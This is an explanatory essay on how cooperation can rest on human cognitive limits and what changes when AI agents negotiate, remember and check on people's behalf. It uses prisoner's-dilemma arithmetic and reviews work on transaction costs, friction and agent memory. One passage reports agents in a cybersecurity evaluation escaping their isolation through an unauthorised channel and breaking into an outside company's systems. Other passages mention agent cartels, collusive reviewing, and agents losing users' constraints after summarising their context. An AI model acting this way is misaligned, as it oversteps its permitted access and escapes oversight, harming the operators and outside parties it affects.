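# Cooperation that depends on human cognitive limits, and what happens when AI agents take part

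## What it means for cooperation to depend on a cognitive limit

Some cooperation seems to work partly because of people's cognitive limits, although these limits are usually considered obstacles. A cognitive limit is a bound on what a person can remember, check, communicate, calculate or choose to feel. The role of these limits in cooperation has become a practical matter as people hand purchasing, negotiation and monitoring to AI agents. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf.

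Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from the same supplier every month. Sometimes a delivery arrives two days late, and sometimes the manufacturer pays a week late. The contract sets a penalty for both, but neither firm claims it, because finding the clause, writing the letter and arguing over it would take more effort than the sum is worth. The trade goes on for years. Economists call an informal agreement like this a relational contract. The parties keep it because the relationship is worth more to them than what they could gain from a single betrayal, not because a court would enforce it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that shared norms let people fill gaps in a written contract.

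If each firm had an agent that noticed every breach and could draft every claim at almost no cost, the leniency might or might not survive, depending on why the two firms cooperate.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the value of the future

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment in early 1950 in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. For the two firms, cooperating means doing the work properly and defecting means cutting corners. The first number in each cell is the supplier's payoff and the second is the manufacturer's.

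| | Manufacturer cooperates | Manufacturer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Supplier defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the manufacturer cooperates, the supplier earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the manufacturer defects, the supplier earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The supplier earns more by defecting in both cases. The manufacturer faces the same choice, so two sensible firms that meet once both defect and earn 1 each.

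In a repeated game, the same parties play many times, so each can later reward or punish how the others act today. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose that both firms cooperate until one defects, and that the other then defects forever. A firm that always cooperates earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that defects today earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

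3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a firm gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is the difference between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. Firms that value next month's trade at least half as much as this month's can therefore sustain cooperation out of self-interest alone. They may still fail to cooperate, because permanent defection is also stable. A firm that expects the other to defect has no reason to cooperate.

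In this calculation, cognitive limits don't help cooperation. A firm needs memory to punish an offence and must check for one to notice it, and faster dealing raises δ by bringing the next round closer. If limits ever help, it must be because of something the simple model leaves out, possibly mistakes. If each firm slips by accident in one round out of a hundred, the first slip comes after about fifty rounds on average, and under permanent punishment it ends cooperation for good. If both firms overlook the slip, for whatever reason, they continue to cooperate.

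### Five limits and a test

Five limits matter in what follows.

- Forgetting. A shopkeeper no longer recalls that a customer paid late three years ago, and gives credit again.
- Costly verification. A buyer opens two boxes out of fifty and takes the rest on trust.
- Slow communication. A rumour about a bank needs days to reach most depositors, and the bank uses the days to find cash.
- Bounded calculation. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues often cooperated over their hundred rounds, although a player who reasons back from a known last round would defect in all of them.
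- Emotional commitment. An angry customer spends more on a complaint than the refund is worth, and shops that expect such anger treat customers fairly.

A cooperative arrangement depends on a cognitive limit if removing that limit, with all else unchanged, makes the arrangement fail or work worse. Each example shows a limit and some cooperation occurring together, which is little evidence that the cooperation depends on the limit.

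To see how the test works, suppose the late delivery entitles the manufacturer to a $200 penalty, a claim costs $500 in staff time, and trade with this supplier brings in $10,000 a year. If claims became free, one kind of manufacturer would start to claim every penalty. The supplier would respond by claiming for every late payment, and soon both firms would spend their meetings on penalties and refuse each other small favours. Their cooperation depended on the cost of claiming. Another kind of manufacturer would still let the $200 go, because it was lenient to protect the $10,000 a year, not to avoid the cost of a claim. While claims cost $500, the two manufacturers behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart unless that cost changes.

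The condition "with all else unchanged" is hard to meet. A firm that brings in an AI agent changes its memory, speed and checking costs at once, so we can't tell which change mattered by comparing the years before and after. It also matters whether one side loses the limit or both do. If a manufacturer can make claims at no cost and its supplier cannot, the manufacturer may simply collect on them.

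The test also does not specify for whom an arrangement works worse. The manufacturer's patience with late deliveries benefits everyone it affects. Two neighbouring petrol stations that keep their prices high are in the same game. Each could take the other's customers with a small price cut, but holds back because it expects a price war to follow. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an explicit agreement. The 3s in the table then come at drivers' expense, and a limit that makes the arrangement fragile protects the drivers. One relationship can include both kinds of cooperation. If the manufacturer also tolerates skipped safety checks, its goodwill puts the people who use the finished product at risk.

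### Which of these limits current AI agents have

AI agents lack some of the cognitive limits that cooperation depends on, as the worry about them assumes, but they share others and have a few constraints of their own.

Slow communication is the human limit that AI agents most clearly lack. People can pass on only so much in an hour, whereas information moves between artificial agents almost instantly, as Hadfield and Koh note. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, supposedly in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. Around 700 of them also helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, to get information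 about the evaluation.

Memory is a more mixed case. A language model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can use at once. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats recall inside the window as perfect in principle, but notes that models use material in the middle of a long window less reliably. The models tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) have windows of between 400,000 and about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Long tasks fill even these windows. The software around the model then replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there.

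Salle and colleagues measured what agents' summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the instructions were to include constraints that should persist. Results varied widely by model, from 2.73 rules lost per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have since had successors, which may do better. In 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. Requirements about what to build disappeared 6% of the time, while instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about 36% of the time. The instructions lost more often are the ones that matter more for cooperation, since a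 promise to a partner is usually a constraint on how to behave.

Many developers add an external store where the agent files facts for later sessions. These stores lose details too, and they also keep facts they should drop. *MemFail* (2026) tested whether stores over-summarise conversations and whether they keep old facts after contradictory ones arrive. It found that a stronger underlying model brought little improvement. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), agents relied heavily on outdated or invalidated entries, and 11 of the 14 systems got worse as the time span grew. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), which used a small and now old model, agents that had the correct fact in context still failed to act on it about half the time.

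None of this closely resembles human forgetting. A person's old grudge tends to fade, but an agent could still treat a partner as in default months after the partner has paid, and forget its own promise to that partner in the same afternoon. The forgetting is also optional, because an operator can keep the complete log on disk. Salle and colleagues gave their agents such a copy and saw no gain in task performance, but someone could still search the log in a dispute over who promised what.

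Checking and calculating still cost money. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that write software use more than 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. One run can use 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, the most expensive runs are no more accurate than mid-priced ones, and the models underestimate their own token use. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing costs far more than its employees, according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

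However, this limit is shrinking fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost under $8 after one year and about 60 cents after two. Suppose the manufacturer's cost of making a claim falls from $500 to $5. The $200 penalty is then worth pursuing but a $3 one is still not, so the effort of claiming would still protect small breaches, but only much smaller ones than before.

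Easy checking is also less useful when the checker tends to make the same errors as whatever it checks. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74 to 79% expected if the errors had been unbiased and independent. Three rounds of debate among the copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error unchanged.

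Those were small models, but larger ones have the problem too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. Every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three somewhat older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Two people who check each other's work make partly different mistakes, but a supplier and a manufacturer that use the same model may misread a clause in the same way and never find out.

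Emotional commitment is harder to classify. Hadfield and Koh note that an owner can in principle choose an agent's preferences quite freely, which would allow a firm to use an agent that punishes every betrayal, however much it loses by doing so. They add that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is optimising, and that recent work disputes whether language models have stable preferences. Owners may therefore have less freedom to choose an agent's preferences in practice.

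The five limits do not include identity because people take it for granted when they deal with each other. A person has one body and, usually, one name. An AI agent's operator can copy the agent, or shut it down and restart it under another name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that there is no sure way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones.

Permanent punishment works only if the partner recognises the cheat next time. Suppose that an agent can defect, buy a fresh identity at a cost c and be fully trusted in the next round. With the payoffs in the table, defection then earns 5 − c in each round, while honesty earns 3. If c is below 2, defection is always the better choice, and no discount factor restores cooperation. Partners can respond by distrusting newcomers, though this also penalises honest ones. If every new identity must spend n rounds at the punishment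 payoff of 1 before anyone cooperates with it, a cheat gives up 2 in each of those rounds. Cooperation then holds, even when identities are free, if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1. Two rounds of probation require a discount factor of at least about 0.62, three require about 0.54, and endless probation requires 1/2, the same as permanent punishment.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) develop a fuller model in which a good reputation attracts business. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also lets the agent take more of other people's money in a single betrayal. If a new identity is easy to get and trust returns quickly, reputation alone may fail to keep the agent honest. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, which deters betrayal but can also make honest work more expensive. Törnberg would attach the agent's record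 to the person or organisation that runs it, since they are harder to replace. The law is not ready for that, because few legal systems hold anyone liable for acts that they could neither foresee nor prevent, as Hadfield and Koh point out.

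## Three views of what happens when the limits are removed

The manufacturer in the earlier example never claims its $200 penalty for a late delivery. Suppose an agent now makes claims free. One prediction is that the leniency will disappear, along with the goodwill it creates. Another is that the two firms will do better than before, because they can now agree on a sensible price for lateness to replace a clause that neither uses. A third is that the outcome will depend on what the firms tell their agents to do and on the rules for how the agents deal with each other.

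People make the same three predictions about courts, job markets, scientific journals and city streets. Most of the writers below concede something to the other views, and these concessions are often as useful as their main claims.

### Limits support cooperation

People in this debate usually use the word "friction" for the time, effort and annoyance that an action involves. *Levels of Friction*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, places actions on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 actions happen by default, level 1 actions are legal and easy, and level 2 actions are available but annoying. The higher levels go up through illegal actions to physically impossible ones. Mowshowitz says current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1, or so close to level 0 that the difference hardly matters.

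Mowshowitz welcomes most of this. He thinks friction is bad by default and would happily hand over his paperwork and phone calls. But he thinks some friction is "load bearing", and gives five reasons why it might be.

The plainest benefit of friction is that it makes harmful actions, such as fraud, theft or excessive noise, more difficult. Other actions are harmless until someone does them ruthlessly and in bulk. A shop can accept returns with few questions because returning goods is enough of a nuisance that most people who do it have a real complaint. Effort can also be a signal, and a handwritten thank-you note is worth something because it took time to write. Effort can ration things too, when charging a price would be impractical or rude. Making one option easier also makes people more likely to choose it over the others. If an agent can file a complaint about a neighbour in a second,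 while a friendly talk still takes an evening, there will be more complaints and fewer talks.

Job applications involve both signalling and rationing. Suppose ten people are well suited to a vacancy and each values a chance at the job at $300. Ninety others are poorly suited, and each values their slim chance at $20. Applying takes $50 worth of time, so only the ten apply, and the employer spends $15 reading each application, or $150 in all. If an AI agent cuts the cost of applying to $1, all hundred apply. The employer must then either spend $1,500 reading every application or read ten chosen at random, of which on average one will come from a suitable person. Every applicant has acted sensibly, but the employer and the ten suitable applicants are worse off. Mowshowitz says this has essentially happened in software, where applying through a public portal now gets nowhere.

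The applicant and the employer will probably never deal with each other again, so the prospect of future dealings does little to keep them honest. The effort of applying partly serves that purpose instead. Most of Mowshowitz's examples involve parties like these, so his argument is stronger for open inboxes and public portals than for two firms that have traded for years.

He adds that the damage can take a long time to appear. People are slow to work out what they can now get away with, so norms erode gradually at first and then quickly. The new norms can be as hard to change as the old ones were. If he is right, a few years without visible damage after AI agents arrive would be weak evidence that none is coming.

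Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, make this argument about writing. Many institutions invite anyone to send them text, and they could handle what arrived because writing was hard. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions after a flood of machine-written stories. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and submitted the result. Schneier and Sanders find the same pattern in letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, academic papers, open source software, hiring, and the courts, where people representing themselves file much of the new material.

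An open submissions desk is a cooperative arrangement in which editors read strangers' work for free and strangers send only work they have taken some trouble over. Clarkesworld closed its desk when people could submit work without taking that trouble, which is close to what it means for cooperation to depend on a limit. Törnberg describes academic peer review similarly. Reviewers gain little from the work each manuscript creates, and the system held together partly because of professional norms and partly because papers took so much effort to produce.

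Institutions have responded by closing to submissions, as Clarkesworld did for a time, or by using AI to sort AI-written text. Schneier and Sanders call the second response an arms race and do not expect the defence to win permanently. They also do not think anyone can withdraw the technology, because capable models run on a laptop.

Schneier and Sanders do not want the old limit back, however, because it never applied equally. Rich people could always pay someone to polish a cover letter or turn an opinion into persuasive prose, and well-funded researchers could hire help with their English. AI gives this help to everyone else. They worry about fraud, such as a lobbyist who sends a thousand letters in the names of a thousand invented citizens. The difficulty of writing held back that lobbyist, but it also held back citizens who had something to say and couldn't write well. So even where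 cooperation depended on the limit, the limit excluded some people.

### Limits obstruct cooperation

The opposing view starts from deals that never happen. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, and three destroy 6 tons. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year.

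Suppose the third steer earns the rancher $2 a year after all other expenses, and the law does not make the rancher pay for damaged crops. The steer then destroys more than it earns. The farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, and the rancher would accept anything above $2, so a payment of $2.50 would leave each of them 50 cents better off.

But making a deal, as Coase describes it, involves finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms on offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. If they come to $1.50, they exceed the $1 that the deal would have gained, so no deal is made and the steer stays. If they fall to 10 cents, the deal goes ahead and leaves 90 cents to share.

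If the law made the rancher pay for the crops, the rancher would not keep a third steer that earned $2 and cost $3 in damages, and no bargain would be needed. When bargaining is free, the herd therefore ends up at two steers under either law, and the law determines only who pays whom. When bargaining costs $1.50, the herd is two steers if the rancher must pay for the crops and three if not. Coase concluded that where bargaining is expensive, it may be better to put both activities inside one firm or have the government set a rule. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he called the case of free bargaining only a stepping stone towards the study of economies where bargaining costs something.

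Much of the transaction cost Coase listed is the time people spend reading, talking, calculating and checking. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that if AI agents can do this work for almost nothing, the world without transaction costs, which Coase used as a stepping stone, starts to look like a realistic prediction. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that each person have an agent that knows their preferences in detail and bargains for them all day.

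In his main example, a delivery truck could drive down a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for entering the street. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs the quickest route to the hospital, the other residents' agents drop their prices to zero.

Nobody does this today because the bargaining would cost more than the deal would save. Suppose a hundred households would each accept 2p for the fumes of one passing van, and the detour would cost the delivery firm £3. The van should go through and the firm should pay the street £2. But if dealing with each household takes even 5p worth of somebody's time, the bargaining costs £5 and there is no deal. The council can then only ban all vans, which costs the firm £3 to spare the residents £2 of harm, or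 let them all in, including those that would save only £1 by using the street.

Krier spends much of the essay on objections, including the holdout problem. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a block, each has a reason to demand an inflated price. He suggests that the owners pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, the software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same clearing price. An owner who overstates their minimum then risks losing the deal without raising their own payment.

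This works for most owners, but not all. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. If all three must agree, the common price has to be at least $50,000, so the third owner sets it. If that owner claims $80,000, they get $80,000 whenever the developer is willing to pay that much. For such cases, Krier also proposes taxing the price an owner claims. Someone who values their house at $10 million to block a project would pay tax on $10 million. That makes bluffing expensive, but it also taxes people who really do love their homes.

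Another objection is that before people can bargain, someone has to decide which rights they start with, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that this is a political choice that no agent can make. He also accepts that wealth distorts the result, since a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell the right to clean air cheaply. He would still have the state enforce agreements and forbid things nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic.

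In his account, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a bargaining group and name a single price to a polluting factory. He says less about who else might use agents this way. Transaction costs also hinder agreements made at other people's expense, and without them the agents of a town's petrol stations could presumably form a group just as fast to fix prices.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious version of the case, about markets rather than streets. They expect gains wherever people now choose badly because choosing well is tedious. For instance, many customers pick the wrong phone contract for how much they call, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent would read the terms, and it could also open many negotiations at once and keep them going for months because its time costs little.

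Shahidi and colleagues are most hopeful about methods of matching people that economists have long admired but seldom been able to use. In the deferred acceptance procedure, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, every job seeker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally holds the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until every job seeker is either held by an employer or has nowhere left to apply. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The procedure requires each side to rank the other, but few people could rank a thousand employers. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could draw up the ranking from a conversation about what its user wants.

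Agents might also ask what people are afraid to ask. A job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave may keep quiet for fear of what the employer will conclude. If every applicant's agent routinely asks every permitted question, the employer can't infer anything about an applicant from the question. In this case, the obstacle to cooperation is the inference that people draw from one another's effort, which is the signal Mowshowitz wants to protect.

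Shahidi and colleagues concede that when applying for jobs takes little effort, employers may get too many applications and struggle to find the right candidate, as in the example of the hundred applicants. Sellers may also respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to end price differences between sellers of the same product, but it largely didn't. Most importantly, adopting an agent can be rational for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

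Because of their cognitive limits, people also waste effort within existing cooperation. In *Micro-Costs*, Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) discuss small demands on attention, such as scheduling polls, verification codes and feedback surveys. They call any attempt to command someone's attention for a while a "cognitive-ask", and define a "micro-cost" as the time, energy and happiness a person loses by responding to a minor cognitive-ask.

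Brennan-Marquez and Maher invent a scene in which an analyst called Abha agrees to speak at a lunchtime panel for her colleagues. She fills in a poll with twenty time slots for a planning call, then answers a second message about the three most popular slots. After the call, she receives a form for her biography, a lunch menu, a survey for the audience and a separate form for the speakers. Each request is reasonable on its own. In another of their scenes, a man applying for food assistance fills in a 22-page form, taken from Connecticut's actual procedure, and then has to prove to a chatbot that he is not a student. They argue that such burdens fall hardest on people who are already struggling and leave the public resentful of institutions in general.

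An agent that answered polls and filled in forms would relieve both the magazine editor and the analyst. But Brennan-Marquez and Maher's explanation of the problem also supports the other side. They say that the expense of recording, organising and sending information once limited the number of requests, which multiplied when that expense fell. The editor and the analyst therefore both suffer because senders can now take up a recipient's time at little expense. If agents also make replying easy, organisations will have even less reason to limit their requests, and people without agents will have to fill in the longer forms themselves.

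ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) goes furthest towards putting the hopeful argument into practice. It sets out a programme by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, to build tools that would let agents that do not trust each other find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. It uses Krier's street example and remarks that nobody will draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution.

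ARIA is more interested in agreements that people cannot make at all. An agent could let its counterpart inspect its code and simulate how it will behave. It could also bind itself to a future course of action with cryptography or secure hardware, or prove that it has erased something. A person could then show a lender their financial history and know that it was erased once the lender had decided. Today they have to trust the lender to delete it. In larger deals, such as company mergers, the same doubt leads firms to withhold information or pay for elaborate legal protection.

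All of this is a plan. ARIA intends to test the tools in open competitions, including against entrants whose only aim will be to make other agents break their security rules. The risks it lists include early agents that leak private information, unequal access, and agents that use cryptography to form cartels against people.

### Design decides

The third view is that people can choose which limits AI agents have, and need not accept either the limits humans happen to have or none at all. An agent that provably erases what it has learned, for example, has a human limit put back on purpose. An agent can also have a rule to forgive the first late delivery, to wait a day before answering an insult, or to give up the power to break a promise.

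Deliberate limits have a clear advantage over accidental ones because they can apply to some failures and not others. The $500 cost of making a claim protected the supplier who was two days late, but it would also have protected one who skipped a safety check. An agent can be instructed to overlook the lateness but report the skipped check. People can also revise those instructions when circumstances change, whereas nobody chose how quickly people forget.

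Writers who start from the other two views often reach this one too. Mowshowitz says that when AI removes a useful friction, the answer is often to add another on purpose. Brennan-Marquez and Maher propose taxes, quotas and bans on petty demands for attention, and a rule requiring firms to sell a version of each product without such demands. Shahidi and colleagues expect social media platforms to charge for each post. They note that the internet company Cloudflare now lets website owners charge AI agents for each visit.

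Törnberg makes the most detailed case, which is about science done by AI agents. He suggests that a system of credits replace the effort that once kept the number of papers down. The people or organisations that run the agents earn credits by providing adequate reviews and use them to submit papers. If a paper needs three reviews and submitting it takes three credits, someone who wants to submit a hundred papers must first supply three hundred reviews.

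The obvious problem is that an agent that can write a hundred papers can also write three hundred reviews. Törnberg foresees superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews, but that second round would have the same problem. Effort limited output because people had little of it to spare. A substitute has to require something that agents or their owners cannot easily produce, such as money, human attention or a verified identity.

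Törnberg would also have reviewers record their judgements before they see anyone else's. Human reviewers used to form their opinions separately, partly because they were busy, lived in different cities and seldom talked to each other. Agents can exchange thousands of messages in a moment, so they need a rule to keep their judgements separate. Even with this rule, agents that run on the same model and share its errors are not independent, so he would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

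He regards theories about human institutions as only a starting point, because they assume participants have lasting identities, care about their reputations and respond to incentives in familiar ways, which may not be true of agents. So he wants experiments in which matched populations of agents do the same work under different rules. An experimenter could then hold the model, the task and the budget fixed and change a single rule, as the test for dependence on a limit requires. But the result would not show how agents behave under that rule when half the participants are people.

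Such experiments are at an early stage, so the claim that design determines the outcome is still mostly a claim about what is possible. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that uses many of these rules, but he offers it as an illustration rather than as evidence that the rules work. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes a short project for ARIA on whether agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and keep to their own agreements.

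### Where the views part

Supporters of the three views don't defend pointless paperwork or think a flood of fake letters is harmless. They disagree on three questions about the limits that turn out to have been useful.

**Can a limit's function be rebuilt on purpose?** A designer who wants to rebuild it has to know what the function was. In the job example, a $20 fee would keep out the ninety poorly suited applicants, who value their chance at only $20, just as $50 worth of effort used to. But the effort may also have made applicants read the job description or given them time to decide that they did not want the job, and a fee does neither.

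The manufacturer is in a harder position. It may never have asked why it ignored late deliveries, so it has no written policy to copy into the agent's instructions. People who believe that limits support cooperation expect many firms to discover what a limit did only after removing it. Those who trust in design reply that a firm can notice the damage and add the missing rule. That is plausible if the harm appears quickly and is easy to reverse, but much less so if Mowshowitz is right that norms decay slowly and are then hard to restore.

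The old frictions waste people's time, so Mowshowitz prefers a tax or a fee where some friction is necessary. If ten applicants each spend $50 worth of time, they lose $500 worth in total, whereas ten $20 fees transfer $200 to someone else. But $20 matters more to an unemployed applicant than to one who already has a good job, so the fee sorts partly by wealth. Requiring effort had a similar fault, since it favoured people with free time or hired help.

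Whoever causes the cost can also pay it, as when websites charge visiting agents, or the public can pay. Krier suggests that governments give people vouchers for agent services, modeled on Swedish school vouchers. The vouchers would be generous for legal representation and civic matters but not for parking disputes. As an alternative, he suggests a basic allowance of computing power that people could spend as they liked. He expects either to be cheap, because work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. That may be too optimistic in adversarial settings. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent does better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and the side with more money would still have the better advocate.

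Krier expects competition between providers to be the main force that makes agents powerful and loyal, because users will leave an agent that serves them badly. The same competition could undermine attempts to build restraint into agents. A job seeker whose agent sends only five careful applications a week will be tempted to switch to one that sends five hundred.

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which leaving the limit on is cooperating and switching it off is defecting. Two firms that trade every month can sustain cooperation through their repeated dealings, as long as each can tell what the other has done. The tools ARIA wants to build might make that easier. A firm could prove that its agent will ignore small breaches if the other firm proves the same about its own agent. A hundred strangers applying for one job have no such relationship, so someone else, such as the employer, the platform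 or the state, has to impose the limit and make it hard to evade.

So competition mainly threatens limits whose benefits go mostly to someone other than the user, such as the editor who has to read the submissions. A manufacturer that overlooks late deliveries to protect a valuable relationship wants a lenient agent, and a provider that sells it a harsh one will lose the customer. Users will also keep some limits that benefit them but that outsiders want removed. For example, two petrol stations that profit from high prices would both pay for agents that are slow to start a price war.

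## Forgetting: do partners cooperate better with short records?

Forgetting seems to help cooperation because nobody can punish an offence they don't remember. But people who forget also fail to recognise cheats or return favours. Which effect matters more depends largely on how many defections are mistakes. If all were deliberate, a partner would have little reason to forget any.

### How one slip spreads

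Tit-for-tat is a milder rule than permanent punishment. A player cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. The player needs to remember only one round and stops punishing as soon as the partner cooperates again.

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier both play tit-for-tat, and in round 5 the supplier's van breaks down.

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
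| Supplier | cooperates | defects (by accident) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Manufacturer | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

The two firms now take turns punishing each other for the last punishment. Each alternates between earning 5 and 0, so it averages 2.5 instead of the 3 it earned before. The pattern ends only when one of them slips again. If the firm that was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating, but if the firm that was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until the next slip.

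Let p be the chance that a firm cooperates in a given round, and ε the chance that a firm slips and does the opposite of what it intended. A firm cooperates in the next round if it correctly copies a cooperation or botches its copy of a defection:

p(next) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

In the long run the two sides are equal, which gives p = 1/2 for any size of ε, so rarer slips only postpone the decline. If firms slip in 1% of rounds, cooperation falls to about 68% after fifty rounds and 57% after a hundred. Eventually all four cells of the payoff table are equally common and each firm earns 2.25 on average.

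A firm that misremembers does the same damage, because it copies a move its partner never made. *Is Cooperative Memory Special?* (2017) credits this result to Molander (1985) and describes several rules that later theorists designed to cope with errors. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player waits for two defections before retaliating. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident recognises the mistake and makes up for it by cooperating. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player forgives a defection with a fixed probability, q.

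A firm can't set q too high, or its partner will take advantage. With the payoffs from the earlier table, a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the first of those rounds. In the next round the partner earns 3 if the generous firm forgives and 0 if it retaliates, so the expected loss is 3(1 − q). The offence doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

A partner could also defect in every round, earning 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round, which doesn't exceed 3 as long as q is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so a firm can forgive one defection in three without making defection more profitable than cooperation. If payoffs in the next round are worth 0.9 times this round's, the limit falls to about 26%.

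That much forgiveness restores cooperation after most accidental defections. When both firms forgive one defection in three and each slips in a share ε of rounds, they cooperate in (1 + ε)/(1 + 4ε) of rounds, which is 97% when ε is 1%.

Now suppose that neither firm is generous. Both play strict tit-for-tat, but each forgets one defection in three and assumes its partner cooperated. An observer would see exactly the same behaviour as in the generous pair, with 97% cooperation. If the firms then hand the relationship to agents that forget nothing, cooperation falls to 50% in the forgetful pair but stays at 97% in the generous pair, because only the forgetful pair's cooperation depended on a cognitive limit.

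### Short records and bad memories in people

The forgetful firms in this example are unusually lucky because they forget only defections. Human experiments suggest that the effect of forgetting depends heavily on what people forget and what they put in its place.

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play a prisoner's dilemma for 150 rounds. Each round, students played against a random, anonymous member of their group of eight, so they could not keep track of one another themselves. Instead, a screen showed them how they and their current partner had treated each other in up to four of their most recent meetings. The number shown ranged from zero to four, depending on the session.

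Without any record, cooperation fell to about 10%. When the screen showed one to four past meetings, cooperation ended above 50% in every session. It was highest with two, at about 60%, which was significantly higher than with four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record made people more loyal to a partner with a clean history. In their fitted model, the chance of betraying such a partner is 30% with one meeting on the screen, 9% with two and under 1% with four. But past defections weighed more heavily than past cooperation, and longer records increased this imbalance. Pairs that had only defected against each other also found it easier to start cooperating when they could see just one meeting.

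This is evidence that a shorter record can help, but the benefit is modest. Going from no record to a short one raised cooperation by some 40 points or more, while cutting the record from four meetings to two added far less. The experiment also shortened the record by limiting what the screen showed, and everything shown was correct, whereas people who forget can also misremember what happened.

*Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) measured how well people remember each partner's latest choice, as tit-for-tat requires. The 216 participants saw a series of simulated partners, each with a name, a photograph and a choice to cooperate or not. They earned five euro cents for each partner's latest choice they later recalled correctly. They were wrong about 10% of the time with five partners, 23% with ten and 24% with fifteen.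 Random guessing is wrong half the time, so participants with ten or fifteen partners were in effect guessing on almost half the questions.

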